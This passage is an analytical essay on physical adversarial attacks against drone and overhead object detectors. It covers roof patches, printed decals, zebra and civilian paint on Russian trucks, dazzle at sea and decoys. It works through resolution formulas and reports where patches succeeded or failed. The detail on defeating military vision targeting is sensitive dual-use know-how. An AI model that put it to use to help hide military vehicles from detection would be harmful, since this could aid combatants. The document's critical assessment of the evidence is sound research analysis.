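Lighting made less difference in the simulation. The decal succeeded in 17 percent of morning views, 12 percent at midday and 11 percent in the evening, always in clear weather. These rates leave out motion blur because the simulated camera stood still for each picture. A truck driving at 15 metres per second moves 3 centimetres during an exposure of 1/500 of a second, which is about half a pixel at a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres. At 1/60 of a second it moves 25 centimetres, and the pattern smears across more than four pixels. That much blur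 hurts the attacker by smearing the pattern, but it also helps by making the truck itself harder to recognise.

### How much detail reaches the sensor

A printed pattern consists of small coloured squares called texels. Shrestha and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of texels that fall within the width of one image pixel:

*ρ* = *R* × *g* / *s*

Shrestha and colleagues used a square decal with 256 texels along each 2-metre side. The number of texels each image pixel spans in one direction is *ρ* = *Rg*/*s*, where *R* is the number of texels along a side, *g* is the ground sample distance in metres per pixel, and *s* is the side length in metres. At 0.056 metres per pixel, *ρ* = 256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.2, so each pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven texels. A checkerboard of single texels, each less than a centimetre wide, would reach the model as plain grey. Dark and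 light stripes need at least one pixel each to show up separately, which sets a band limit of about 5.6 centimetres per stripe. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern during the calculation so that the program can't use finer detail.

For a camera like the simulated one, pointing straight down, the formula gives these values:

| Height | Ground sample distance | Pixels across a 2 m decal | Texels per pixel |
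|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.8 cm | 71 | 3.6 |
| 40 m | 5.6 cm | 36 | 7.2 |
| 60 m | 8.4 cm | 24 | 11 |
| 120 m | 17 cm | 12 | 22 |

The number of texels per pixel also depends on how finely the attacker draws the pattern. Drawing the same decal with 512 texels doubles this ratio, but the camera records the same picture. The number of pixels across the decal is a better guide to how much of the pattern can reach the model.

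The decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 69 percent of nearly vertical views from below 30 metres, 18 percent between 30 and 40, 7 percent between 40 and 50, and 4 percent above 50. Shrestha and colleagues consider this decline consistent with the formula, but the formula probably explains only part of it. They had already smoothed the decal for a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, which corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. Little of its detail should disappear below that height, yet most of the decline occurs there. Each height band contains only 55 to 68 usable views of three vehicles, so differences between the vehicles may have contributed.

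### Separating the pattern from the covering

A size-matched control is a comparison object of the same size as the decal, in the same place, which lets researchers subtract the effect of covering the roof:

net success = success rate with the computed pattern − success rate with the control

Shrestha and colleagues used an ordinary cargo marking as the control and subtracted its success rate from the decal's. Against detectors, this removed much of an already small effect. FCOS, a public detector, lost the vehicle in 5.3 percent of views with the printable decal and 4.9 percent with the cargo marking, so the decal's calculated pattern added 0.4 percentage points. RetinaNet, the detector that the simulated attacker knew fully, lost it in 5.1 and 3.4 percent. The net success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points for any detector with either set of colours. Shrestha and colleagues estimate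 that the presence of any object accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw success against detectors. Their figures put the lower end nearer a third, because Faster R-CNN lost the vehicle in 3.2 percent of views with the screen-colour decal and 1.1 percent with the control.

The result also depends on which control the researchers choose. SegFormer-B0 lost the vehicle in 12.7 percent of views with the printable decal, 8.2 percent with a plain grey square of the same size and 0.1 percent with the cargo marking. The decal's net success is 12.6 points measured against the cargo marking, which would suggest that nearly all of the effect came from the computation, but only 4.5 points measured against the grey square. A cargo marking may resemble things the model has learned to expect on trucks, while a grey square may look more like road.

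Woo and Lee's tests on image files also suggest that covering the roof matters more than the computed pattern, since random patches produced most of the roof patch's effect on detection quality. An attacker may not care whether a computed pattern or a plain sheet hides the truck, as long as the detector misses it, but a defender has to decide whether to prepare for computed patterns or for anything large laid across a roof.

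### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues also had a professional drone photographer film their Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove through dense foliage and open high desert. They attached one or more printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran the footage through three Faster R-CNN detectors. Two were trained on satellite images of towns and suburbs, and the third on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert.

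In image files, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero for every model. Outdoors, the models detected the unpatched Jeep in most frames, and the printed patches disrupted detection only below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly.

Even at 100 feet, the patches did not hide the Jeep in the frames that Zhang and colleagues show. The detectors drew two boxes around parts of the vehicle instead of one around the whole. This counts as an error in a benchmark, but an analyst looking at the screen would still know that something was there. The report shows sample frames from the outdoor results but gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how often the patches worked at low height.

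The digital and outdoor tests are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran the digital test by pasting patches into images from the models' training datasets, so for two of the three models, the outdoor test changed the printing, camera, vehicle and landscape all at once. If they had also pasted the patches into the desert footage, they could have separated the loss caused by printing from the loss caused by an unfamiliar scene. Their comparison footage showed the Jeep with no patch, so it doesn't show what effect a plain sheet would have had.

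### Printed patches on and around cars

Du and colleagues tested printed patches on and near cars and reported in 2022 that the attack worked outdoors, a more favourable result for the attacker. Woo and Lee also present outdoor results in 2026, but they credit Du and colleagues in the caption of their results table, and the values and frame counts match those in the earlier paper. The two publications therefore appear to report the same field test.

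The test used three cars and covered 5,225 frames of a side street, filmed from about 40 metres up, and 2,126 frames of a car park, filmed by a drone at about 60 metres. The cars were grey, white and blue. The roof patch was a sheet of coated paper measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. An alternative design used strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. The effect is measured by the objectness score ratio, which is the average score in frames with the patch divided by the average in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 would reduce an average score of 0.9 to about 0.23, well below a typical detection threshold. A ratio of 0.75 would reduce it to only 0.68, and the detector would usually still find the car.

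On the side street, roof patches gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.29 on parked cars and 0.34 and 0.29 on moving ones, so movement weakened the attack only slightly. In the car park, the ratio was 0.21 in the shade but 0.51 and 0.75 in the sun. Glare from the coated paper could explain the difference, but the cars and the height also varied, and sunlight had little effect on the street. The strips worked less well than the roof patches on the street, with ratios of 0.43 and 0.75.

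The order was reversed in Woo and Lee's image files, where a frame of strips left an average of 14 percent of the car's original score and the roof patch left 27 percent. Their explanation is that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in place on it, while strips on the ground depend on exact placement and an unobstructed view of the surroundings. Resolution may also have contributed, because at 5.6 centimetres per pixel a 20-centimetre strip is fewer than four pixels wide, while the shorter side of the roof patch covers 15.

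The roof patch shows almost no digital-to-physical gap on the side street, where the printed sheets left 20 to 34 percent of the score. This comparison is only approximate if the field data belong to Du and colleagues, because the digital and printed patches then probably come from separate calculations. The outdoor table contains no random or plain sheets, so it is harder to establish how much of the reduction came from the pattern. In image files, a random roof patch left about 71 percent of the score. The printed sheets on the street reduced the score much more than that, but the weakest car-park result left 75 percent.

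### Model vehicles at reduced distance

Shrestha and colleagues took a cheaper route to a physical test. The length of an object in a picture, in pixels, is

*L*px = *f* × *L* / *d*

where *L* is its real length, *d* its distance, and *f* the focal length in pixels. If both the object and its distance shrink by the same factor, the picture stays the same size. The researchers printed small versions of their decal, put them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from the same position. They did this indoors and on a driveway. At full scale, 21 of the 24 pairs of photographs corresponded to heights within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres.

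RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs without the decal, and it also found it in all 21 with the decal. Zero successes in 21 attempts does not prove a success rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)²¹. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

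The simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, just below the bound. If the decal worked as well in print as in simulation, about one test in 15 would still produce no successes in 21 attempts. Shrestha and colleagues therefore report that they did not detect transfer to the physical world, without claiming that it is absent. They estimate that settling the question would take about a hundred pairs.

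Their bound is probably too tight. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and Shrestha and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent observations. Counting each position as one attempt gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.35. With that bound, the decal could have worked nearly three times as well in print as in simulation without the test detecting it.

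The only success occurred in a pair taken from closer than the simulated range, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. One case is weak evidence about a rate, but it fits the pattern of patches working best at close range. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. Scaling preserves the number of pixels but does not reproduce the finish of real paint, haze over long distances or aircraft vibration.

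### One frame in a hundred

The 3.3-second estimate that Zhang and colleagues gave for a disguise with 99 percent success comes from a simple formula. If a disguise works in a share *q* of frames and the camera records *f* frames per second, the average time between detections is

1 / (*f* × (1 − *q*)) = 1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

The average holds whether or not the frames are independent. But Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the defender could reconstruct the vehicle's path depends on their assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, the chance that a vehicle stays undetected for one minute is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million.

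Suppose instead that frames recorded close together all succeed or all fail. The disguise still works in 99 percent of frames overall, but the detections arrive in blocks:

| Frames that share one outcome | Average time from one detected block to the next | Chance of staying undetected for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds | about 1 in 70 million |
| 1 second of video | 100 seconds | 55 percent |
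| 10 seconds of video | 17 minutes | 94 percent |

Blocks of exactly one or ten seconds simplify the arithmetic, but neighbouring frames probably do give similar results. A patch's effect depends strongly on height and angle, and neither changes much in a thirtieth of a second. In the photographs that Shrestha and colleagues took of model vehicles, the decal lowered the detector's score by no more than about 0.01 on average at six of the seven camera positions, but by 0.15 at the remaining one. The result seems to have depended far more on position than on chance differences between shots. Sensor noise and video compression do vary from frame to frame, though, and can push a score that is already close to the threshold back and forth across it. A moving vehicle's background also changes continually. Real footage falls somewhere between the rows of the table, but none of these tests measured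 where.

Grouping also helps the defender. Thirty detections in a row give a tracker a position, a direction and a speed, whereas the software might discard a single detection as a false alarm. A drone circling the target will also spend some time at any angle where the disguise fails. The attacker gains most when the drone passes over once and leaves.

The 99 percent figure is very generous to the attacker. At the simulated rate of 12.1 percent, the detector would find the vehicle in about 88 of every 100 frames, so the vehicle would not stay hidden for long however the missed frames were grouped. Zhang and colleagues could therefore show that printed patches of this strength are a poor way to hide a moving vehicle from video without assuming that frames are independent. They needed that assumption only for their claim about a disguise much better than any they tested.

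### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the literature contains selected examples. Du and colleagues, however, greatly reduced scores at heights of 40 and 60 metres, where the Jeep patches had already stopped working.

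| | Zhang and colleagues | Du and colleagues, as given by Woo and Lee | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One Jeep in foliage and desert | Three cars on a street and in a car park | Two die-cast model vehicles |
| Camera height | Up to 120 m | About 40 and 60 m | 12 to 49 m at full scale |
| Detector | Three versions of Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet |
| Result in print | Effect gone above about 30 m | Score reduced to 20–75 percent | No success in 21 pairs |

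Height alone cannot explain the disagreement, since the patches worked at greater heights in the more successful test. The number of pixels across the patch is what counts, and that also depends on the lens, the sensor and the size of the sheet. The training pictures don't fully explain the disagreement either, because Woo and Lee's detector and one of those used on the Jeep were trained on the same public collection of overhead car pictures. The settings differed, however. Unlike cars on a street, a Jeep in the desert does not resemble that collection, and a patch computed only on town scenes had to work in the desert.

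The two studies also measured success differently. Du and colleagues averaged the detector's score, which can fall a long way while the detector still reports the car. Shrestha and colleagues counted only complete losses of the vehicle. In three simulated successes they illustrate, the highest scores remaining after the attack were between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector would still have reported all three vehicles.

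There is also less independent evidence for a large gap than the literature suggests. Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and colleagues' technical account of the RAND patch tests and a paper by Woo and Lee as pointing in the same direction as their own study. But Woo and Lee's field data appear to be those of Du and colleagues, whose paper Shrestha and colleagues list separately as evidence that the attack does transfer. Without the double counting, one outdoor test found a strong effect on cars, another found a weak effect on a Jeep that disappeared with height, and a small indoor and driveway test was inconclusive.

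Zhang and colleagues' most quoted claim, that an opponent would need patches at least the size of football fields, is an estimate for distances far beyond those they flew. They compare their drone with an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking at a target up to 250 kilometres away. With an unchanged camera, climbing from 100 to 25,000 feet makes each pixel cover 250 times the width of ground, so a one-metre patch would have to grow to 250 metres. But reconnaissance aircraft carry longer lenses for this reason, and doubling the focal length halves the required patch size. The angle is harder for the attacker to overcome. At that height and 250 kilometres from the target, the line of sight is less than two degrees above the horizontal, so a patch lying flat appears at no more than about 3 percent of its length.

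Any camera that can recognise a truck will also capture some pixels of a large patch on its roof, but reproducing the patch's pattern takes more detail than recognising the truck. At a ground sample distance of 50 centimetres, a two-metre patch is four pixels wide, enough to show a few blotches of colour. A detector trained on small objects may still find the truck at that resolution. The attack is more likely to work against a small drone with a wide lens flying a few tens of metres above the truck, where the same patch spans 30 pixels or more.

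## Paint and disguise that involve no computation

Computed patches lose much of their effect because a printer or a distant camera can't reproduce their fine detail. Broad black and white stripes have little fine detail, and a stripe 30 centimetres wide is still three pixels wide in an image with a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres. If the stripes cover the whole truck, a camera can see some of them from any side. Such paint can mislead a detector even if the painter knows nothing about the model.

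### Appearances missing from the training images

Several rules may fit a detector's training set equally well. Suppose every truck in the set is dark green. The rules "a long box with a cab and wheels" and "a dark green oblong on a road" then find the same trucks, so the loss function does not favor the first. The finished model probably relies on a mixture of the two. A striped truck satisfies only the first rule, so its score falls to the extent that the model relied on the second. Engineers call such a picture out of distribution, meaning that it falls outside the range of the training examples. An ordinary detector has no separate output for unfamiliar objects, so it omits a striped truck with a low score just as it omits a bush.

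The five-pixel detector from the earlier example gives a plain grey truck a score of 0.60, against a threshold of 0.50. If a soldier paints each pixel black or white at random, the average score over the 32 possible results is still 0.60, but single scores range from −0.2 to 1.4, and 14 of the 32 fall below the threshold. Regular stripes that start with black score 0.40 and hide the truck, while stripes that start with white score 0.80 and make it easier to find. Random paint spreads the scores without lowering their average, which helps a truck that scored only slightly above the threshold. The example overstates the effect of random paint, because in a detector with many thousands of inputs, most of the random gains and losses cancel out. In Woo and Lee's image files, random strips around a car likewise had a far weaker effect than computed ones.

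Two well-known experiments on classifiers support the explanation. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested networks on pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another. A standard network classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people went by the outline. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) kept the surfaces unchanged and turned computer models of familiar objects, such as vehicles, into random positions. A classifier that recognised the objects in their usual positions misclassified them in 97 percent of possible positions. About three quarters of the positions that fooled it also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on different pictures. Both groups used networks trained on everyday photographs, and newer models trained on far more pictures may be harder to fool.

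### Marines in a cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once tested whether US Marines could evade a system for detecting people. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, recounts the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) as Phil Root, a DARPA official, described it to him. For six days, engineers improved the system while the Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

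The Marines had no access to the model's parameters, but they knew it had learned from examples of them walking upright, which suggested that they should avoid moving that way. The Russian army has similar knowledge of Ukrainian detectors because it knows what its own trucks usually look like.

The story is an official's recollection. Scharre gives no false alarm rate, and no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally on the last day, so it's unclear how good the detector was. Any human guard would have noticed a box moving across a traffic circle.

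### Tyres on bombers

The War Zone, a US site on military affairs, reports in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that old tyres first appeared on Russian bombers and strike aircraft in about August 2023. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base. The site suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that use image-matching seekers. Such a seeker compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target, and dark rings across the wings make the two less alike.

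At a panel on AI in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark supports only part of The War Zone's theory, although The War Zone treats it as confirmation. She described how tyres affect computer-vision models in general and gave no figures. In the words The War Zone quotes, she did not explain why Russian crews had put tyres on their planes or mention any Ukrainian weapon that missed because of them. Moore was also concerned that programmers could spend a lot of time teaching a model about tyres and gain very little once the opponent tried something else.

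### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of military trucks in bold black and white. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reproduces one from 31 May of a KamAZ truck in zebra stripes. The War Zone found two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one of fairly straight bands and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres.

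The paint appeared while Ukraine was stepping up attacks on supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The weapons used include the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene drone. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, gives a reported price of $6,000 and describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which an operator picks an object that the software may have flagged and the drone flies into it. *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article from Vesti.bg based on reporting by The Telegraph, says the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Such footage would have contained few or no striped trucks.

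Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector may associate Russian vehicles with forest green or with the letter "Z" painted on many of them. If the stripes are missing from its training pictures, he said, they "would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". He added that a military detector has to stay narrow, because nobody wants a model trained on military buses to mistake school buses for military ones. A narrow detector is also more likely to miss a truck with unusual paint.

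Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, also thinks the stripes may work better than many people assume, but only briefly. The defender would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, he told RFE/RL, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". His own UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2026) writes in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that experts "confirm" that zebra patterns can mislead optical systems. "Confirm" is too strong, because De Cubber and Humphreys were reasoning from how detectors learn. One of the Russian bloggers expected the stripes to have no effect on modern algorithms and said that only combat experience would tell.

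Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is adapting too, but declined to give specifics. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, reports that a spokesperson told the magazine in July that Ukraine was adapting faster. It is unclear from either statement whether the stripes had caused any misses.

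Nobody has published a detection rate for striped trucks. The closest published test is Løkken and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to disguise frigates with a checkerboard, but the pattern covered only part of each ship, and the task was not to detect a truck on a road. A cheap direct test would be to film the same truck from a drone in green, in plain white and in stripes. Comparing the striped truck with the white one would separate the effect of the stripes from the effect of not being green.

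Strike records can't replace such a test. According to Vesti.bg, the open-source intelligence group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but the article does not sort them by paint. Even a sorted list would be hard to interpret without knowing how many trucks of each kind were on the roads. If 10 percent of trucks had stripes and the paint made no difference, about 13 of the 130 strikes should hit striped trucks. A count of 5 would suggest that the paint helps, unless the striped trucks also drove on safer roads. It is just as plausible that they drove on more dangerous ones, because an army would probably paint the trucks on those routes first.

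### Orange trucks, a cargo ship and painted drones

Similar paint soon appeared on other equipment. Infobae reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. УНІАН's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж* describes the *Mechta S*, a Russian cargo ship photographed in Istanbul in a geometric scheme. The Ukrainian agency interprets the paint as another attempt to confuse AI-guided drones and quotes Russian commenters who expected little from it.

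Painting military trucks in ordinary civilian colours is another kind of disguise. TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет* reports that Russian military trucks had changed from blue to orange, according to Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a centre that studies the Russian occupation. He did not know whether the change was meant to confuse AI or the blue paint had run out. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* notes that both colours are typical of road-maintenance and municipal vehicles. If the paint is meant to imitate those vehicles, a drone operator must stop to check each truck or may let it pass.

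Stripes should be easier than orange paint for a retrained model to learn, once enough pictures exist, because a striped truck resembles nothing else on the road, while an orange one looks like many civilian trucks. A model that learned to report orange trucks as military would also report road crews, an error that could kill people on roads that soldiers and civilians share. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana that stripes also carry some risk, because an aggressively trained system might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building.

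Цензор.НЕТ's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"* reports that operators of Ukraine's SIGNUM battalion spotted a truck carrying rockets, brightly repainted in civilian colours, and destroyed it with a drone. The battalion released the video, and it would have no video of a truck that nobody noticed, so the case shows that the disguise can fail but not how often it does. Public reports do not seem to include a strike on a truck with zebra stripes, or a confirmed case of retraining on such stripes.

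### What the stripes cost

The most common objection to the stripes is that people can see them. Infobae notes that most combat drones still have a human pilot, and the markings will hardly fool a person. Fast Company (2026), a US business magazine, calls this a self-defeating flaw, because a soldier watching the video will spot a striped truck more easily than a green one and can attack without help from software.

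This objection assumes that the soldier is watching. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's method of attack could let one operator oversee several drones at once, and such an operator would look mainly at what the software flags. If the software flags a truck with probability *a*, and the operator notices an unflagged truck with probability *h*, the chance that somebody finds it is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

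Suppose the software flags 80 percent of green trucks but only 40 percent of striped ones. An operator watching one video feed might notice 60 percent of the green trucks it missed and 90 percent of the striped ones it missed. An operator watching many feeds might notice only 10 percent of those green trucks and 30 percent of those striped ones.

| Operator | Green truck found | Striped truck found |
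|---|---|---|
| Watches one feed | 92 percent | 94 percent |
| Watches many feeds | 82 percent | 58 percent |

All of these inputs are invented, but they show why commentators can disagree about the same paint. Stripes put a truck at slightly more risk from an attentive pilot but protect it from an operator who relies on the software to search. Brave1 assured RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, but nobody is asked to authorise a strike on a truck that went unnoticed. The War Zone also assumes that the painters mainly want to avoid detection during the automated search.

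Stripes can make a truck easier to identify, even for software. The War Zone observes that no other vehicle on the battlefield looks like this. A drone trained to recognise the pattern could therefore classify any truck that has it as Russian. Green paint is less distinctive because some Ukrainian vehicles are green too.

Paint also does little against a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat. Marijan told Modern Ghana that dazzle would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on such a camera. Defense Express, a Ukrainian trade publication cited by Vesti.bg, thinks an operator using one might not even notice the stripes. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI, however, thinks the outcome depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage.

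### Dazzle paint at sea

The stripes take their popular name from dazzle paint, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 for British ships, then being sunk in large numbers by German submarines. The paint was meant to spoil the aim of a person looking through a periscope. A torpedo running at 35 knots takes about 55 seconds to cover a kilometre, during which a ship sailing at 10 knots moves some 285 metres. The submarine's commander therefore had to aim well ahead of the ship, using an estimate of its speed and course. Wilkinson's contrasting shapes and painted false bow waves were meant to distort that estimate.

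A drone that steers towards its target until impact can keep correcting its aim. УНІАН cites Defense Express's objection that dazzle was made to defeat naval rangefinders and suited only large ships at long distances. This is a good argument against expecting dazzle to have the same effect on a road in Ukraine, but it does not apply to the effect that De Cubber and Humphreys describe, in which the detector fails to recognise the truck.

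The record of dazzle at sea is mixed. Fast Company gives figures from a British Admiralty analysis of 1918:

| | Dazzle ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which submarines attacked | 1.47 percent | 1.12 percent |
| Ships that sank after a torpedo hit | 43 percent | 54 percent |
| Hits that struck amidships | 41 percent | 52 percent |

Submarines attacked painted ships more often but hit them in less damaging places. If attacks on both groups were equally likely to hit, multiplying the first two rows gives almost equal risks of sinking per sailing, in a ratio of 0.63 to 0.60. The share of attacks that hit, which dazzle was supposed to reduce, is missing.

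American figures appear much more favorable to the paint, but they don't account for how many painted and unpainted ships were at sea, or whether the painted ones sailed in convoys more often. Between March and November 1918, submarines sank 78 unpainted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons and 18 painted ones.

Experiments on dazzle, like many tests of patches, have lacked an adequate control. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at MIT, had observers judge the heading of painted model ships through a periscope, and they made large errors. Tim Meese and Samantha Strong of Aston University re-examined his work in 2025 and found this flaw. They repeated the test with his photographs and with copies from which they had removed the paint. Observers misjudged the plain ships too, because ships tend to look as if they are sailing along the horizon. This "horizon effect" occurs without the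 paint's crossing lines, although Fast Company attributes it to them. The paint added a smaller error of its own.

### Attackers who do not compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argue that people who defeat machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tricks. Tyres and house paint would probably count among them. The gradient measures how much each pixel influences the score, and most programs that compute patches rely on it.

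Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to spend resources on a more elaborate method than the result requires. A working system also has parts besides the model, such as fixed rules and human reviewers, that may be easier to get around. Their evidence comes from commercial security. Criminals who build phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, try to get past image-based detectors by, for example, blurring or cropping the company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should state what resources and knowledge an attack requires, and should study whole systems along with the people who run them.

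The military cases fit this argument, but they are weak evidence of how common simple methods are. A photograph of a swirling pattern does not show whether somebody computed it, and the best computed camouflage might look too ordinary for anyone to photograph. Unlike phishing gangs, armies run laboratories and can recover drones that crash with the model on board, and protecting a single bomber may justify months of work.

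If Humphreys is right, once a model has been retrained on the first simple patterns, the painter can respond with another simple pattern. A new design takes a few cans of paint and an afternoon, while the defender needs thousands of new pictures each time, so it may be a long time before computing a gradient is worth the effort. The defender could break this cycle by training on many artificial paint schemes at once, but The War Zone considers it unclear how hard it would be to prepare a model for an endless variety of patterns.

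Research on optimised patterns is useful for estimating the most that a well-informed attacker could achieve, but it is a poor guide to which attacks a detector will meet first. Most experiments with computed patches leave out hand-made alternatives or include only a single plain or random sheet as a control. Researchers could treat stripes, tarpaulins and tyres as attacks in their own right and report how much a computed pattern improves on the best of them. If the improvement is only a few percentage points, an opponent has little reason to compute a pattern.

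## Decoys and false targets

A decoy protects equipment by giving the opponent a false positive to find, whereas stripes and tyres make the equipment itself harder to recognise. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, links the growing importance of decoys to the spread of drones, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026). Constant surveillance from the air leaves few places to hide a large vehicle.

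The most obvious benefit of a decoy is that the enemy wastes a munition on it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) gives estimates of $1 million to $6.5 million for one Kalibr, a Russian cruise missile. The trade is less favorable against cheap weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a Pokrovsk veteran who has since founded a decoy company puts high-end inflatable vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000. A mass-produced attack drone costs about $400 before its sensor and explosive. Losing an inflatable tank to one such drone therefore loses money, unless the decoy also kept the drone away from something valuable.

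Firing at a decoy can also reveal the shooter. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes a Russian decoy drone that uses a live camera to locate Ukrainian air defences in its last moments and relay their positions. Even if nobody fires at a decoy, people must spend time checking it, and repeated false alarms lower their trust in the system. Zhang and colleagues left deception for future work, so their Jeep trials include no figures for it.

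### Ten launchers and a hundred decoys

Suppose an area contains 10 real missile launchers and 100 decoys. A detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 60 percent of the decoys, which makes 9 + 60 = 69 alarms. Only 9 of them, or 13 percent, are real. In general, with *R* real targets, *D* decoys, and detection rates *a* for the real ones and *b* for the decoys,

share of alarms that are real = *aR* / (*aR* + *bD*)

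| Situation | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 60 | 13 percent |
| Detector finds every launcher | 10 | 60 | 14 percent |
| Detector flags 30 percent of decoys | 9 | 30 | 23 percent |
| Detector flags 10 percent of decoys | 9 | 10 | 47 percent |
| Higher threshold: 60 percent of launchers, 20 percent of decoys | 6 | 20 | 23 percent |
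| Only 10 decoys in the area | 9 | 6 | 60 percent |

Finding the tenth launcher hardly changes the result, but learning to tell launchers from decoys helps the defender far more. Raising the detection threshold is quicker than retraining, and in this example it increases the share of alarms that are real to 23 percent, but the detector then misses four launchers instead of one. Decoys can therefore hide real equipment indirectly, by leading the defender to make the detector less sensitive.

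The last row is probably closer to practice in Ukraine than the first. *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025), an American article translated by the Ukrainian magazine Focus, cites a BBC report that fakes make up more than half of some weapon types deployed in Ukraine. Volunteers there supply plywood M777 howitzers that soldiers can assemble in minutes.

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices something that the detector missed. If a reviewer approves 90 percent of the real launchers and 20 percent of the decoys, about 8 launchers and 12 decoys remain, and the share of real launchers rises to 40 percent. If the decoys are good enough that the reviewer approves 80 percent of them, 48 remain and the share is 14 percent, hardly better than with no review. At ten minutes per alarm, checking all 69 takes one person eleven and a half hours, and a wheeled launcher may have left by then.

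An attacker may also decide to fire at doubtful targets. A strike is worth its cost if the chance that the target is real, multiplied by the value of destroying it, exceeds the price of the missile. If that chance is 13 percent and a missile costs $1 million, destroying a launcher must be worth at least $7.7 million to the attacker. At $6.5 million per missile, the threshold rises to about $50 million.

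### Who or what the decoys fooled

Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher, deceived people, if Ukrainian officials are right. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* cites an August 2022 Washington Post report in which an unnamed senior official said the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr missiles after a few weeks. Ukrainska Pravda gives the period as the first week. The copies could look real in video from Russian drones, which passed their locations to missile ships in the Black Sea. Neither account mentions recognition software in the drones or missiles. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, thought it unclear whether Russia knew about the decoys but fired anyway because it considered a chance of hitting a real HIMARS worth the missiles.

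A US diplomat told the Post that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. An army that counts destroyed decoys as launchers will underestimate how many launchers its opponent has left. American intelligence faced the same problem in Iran in 2026. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reports that the Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks. But many of the sites may have held dummies. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*, summarising a New York Times report of 3 April, says analysts did not know how many of the launchers hit were real. US forces used Maven in this campaign, so its detectors may have flagged some of the dummies, but neither summary says whether software or people picked them out.

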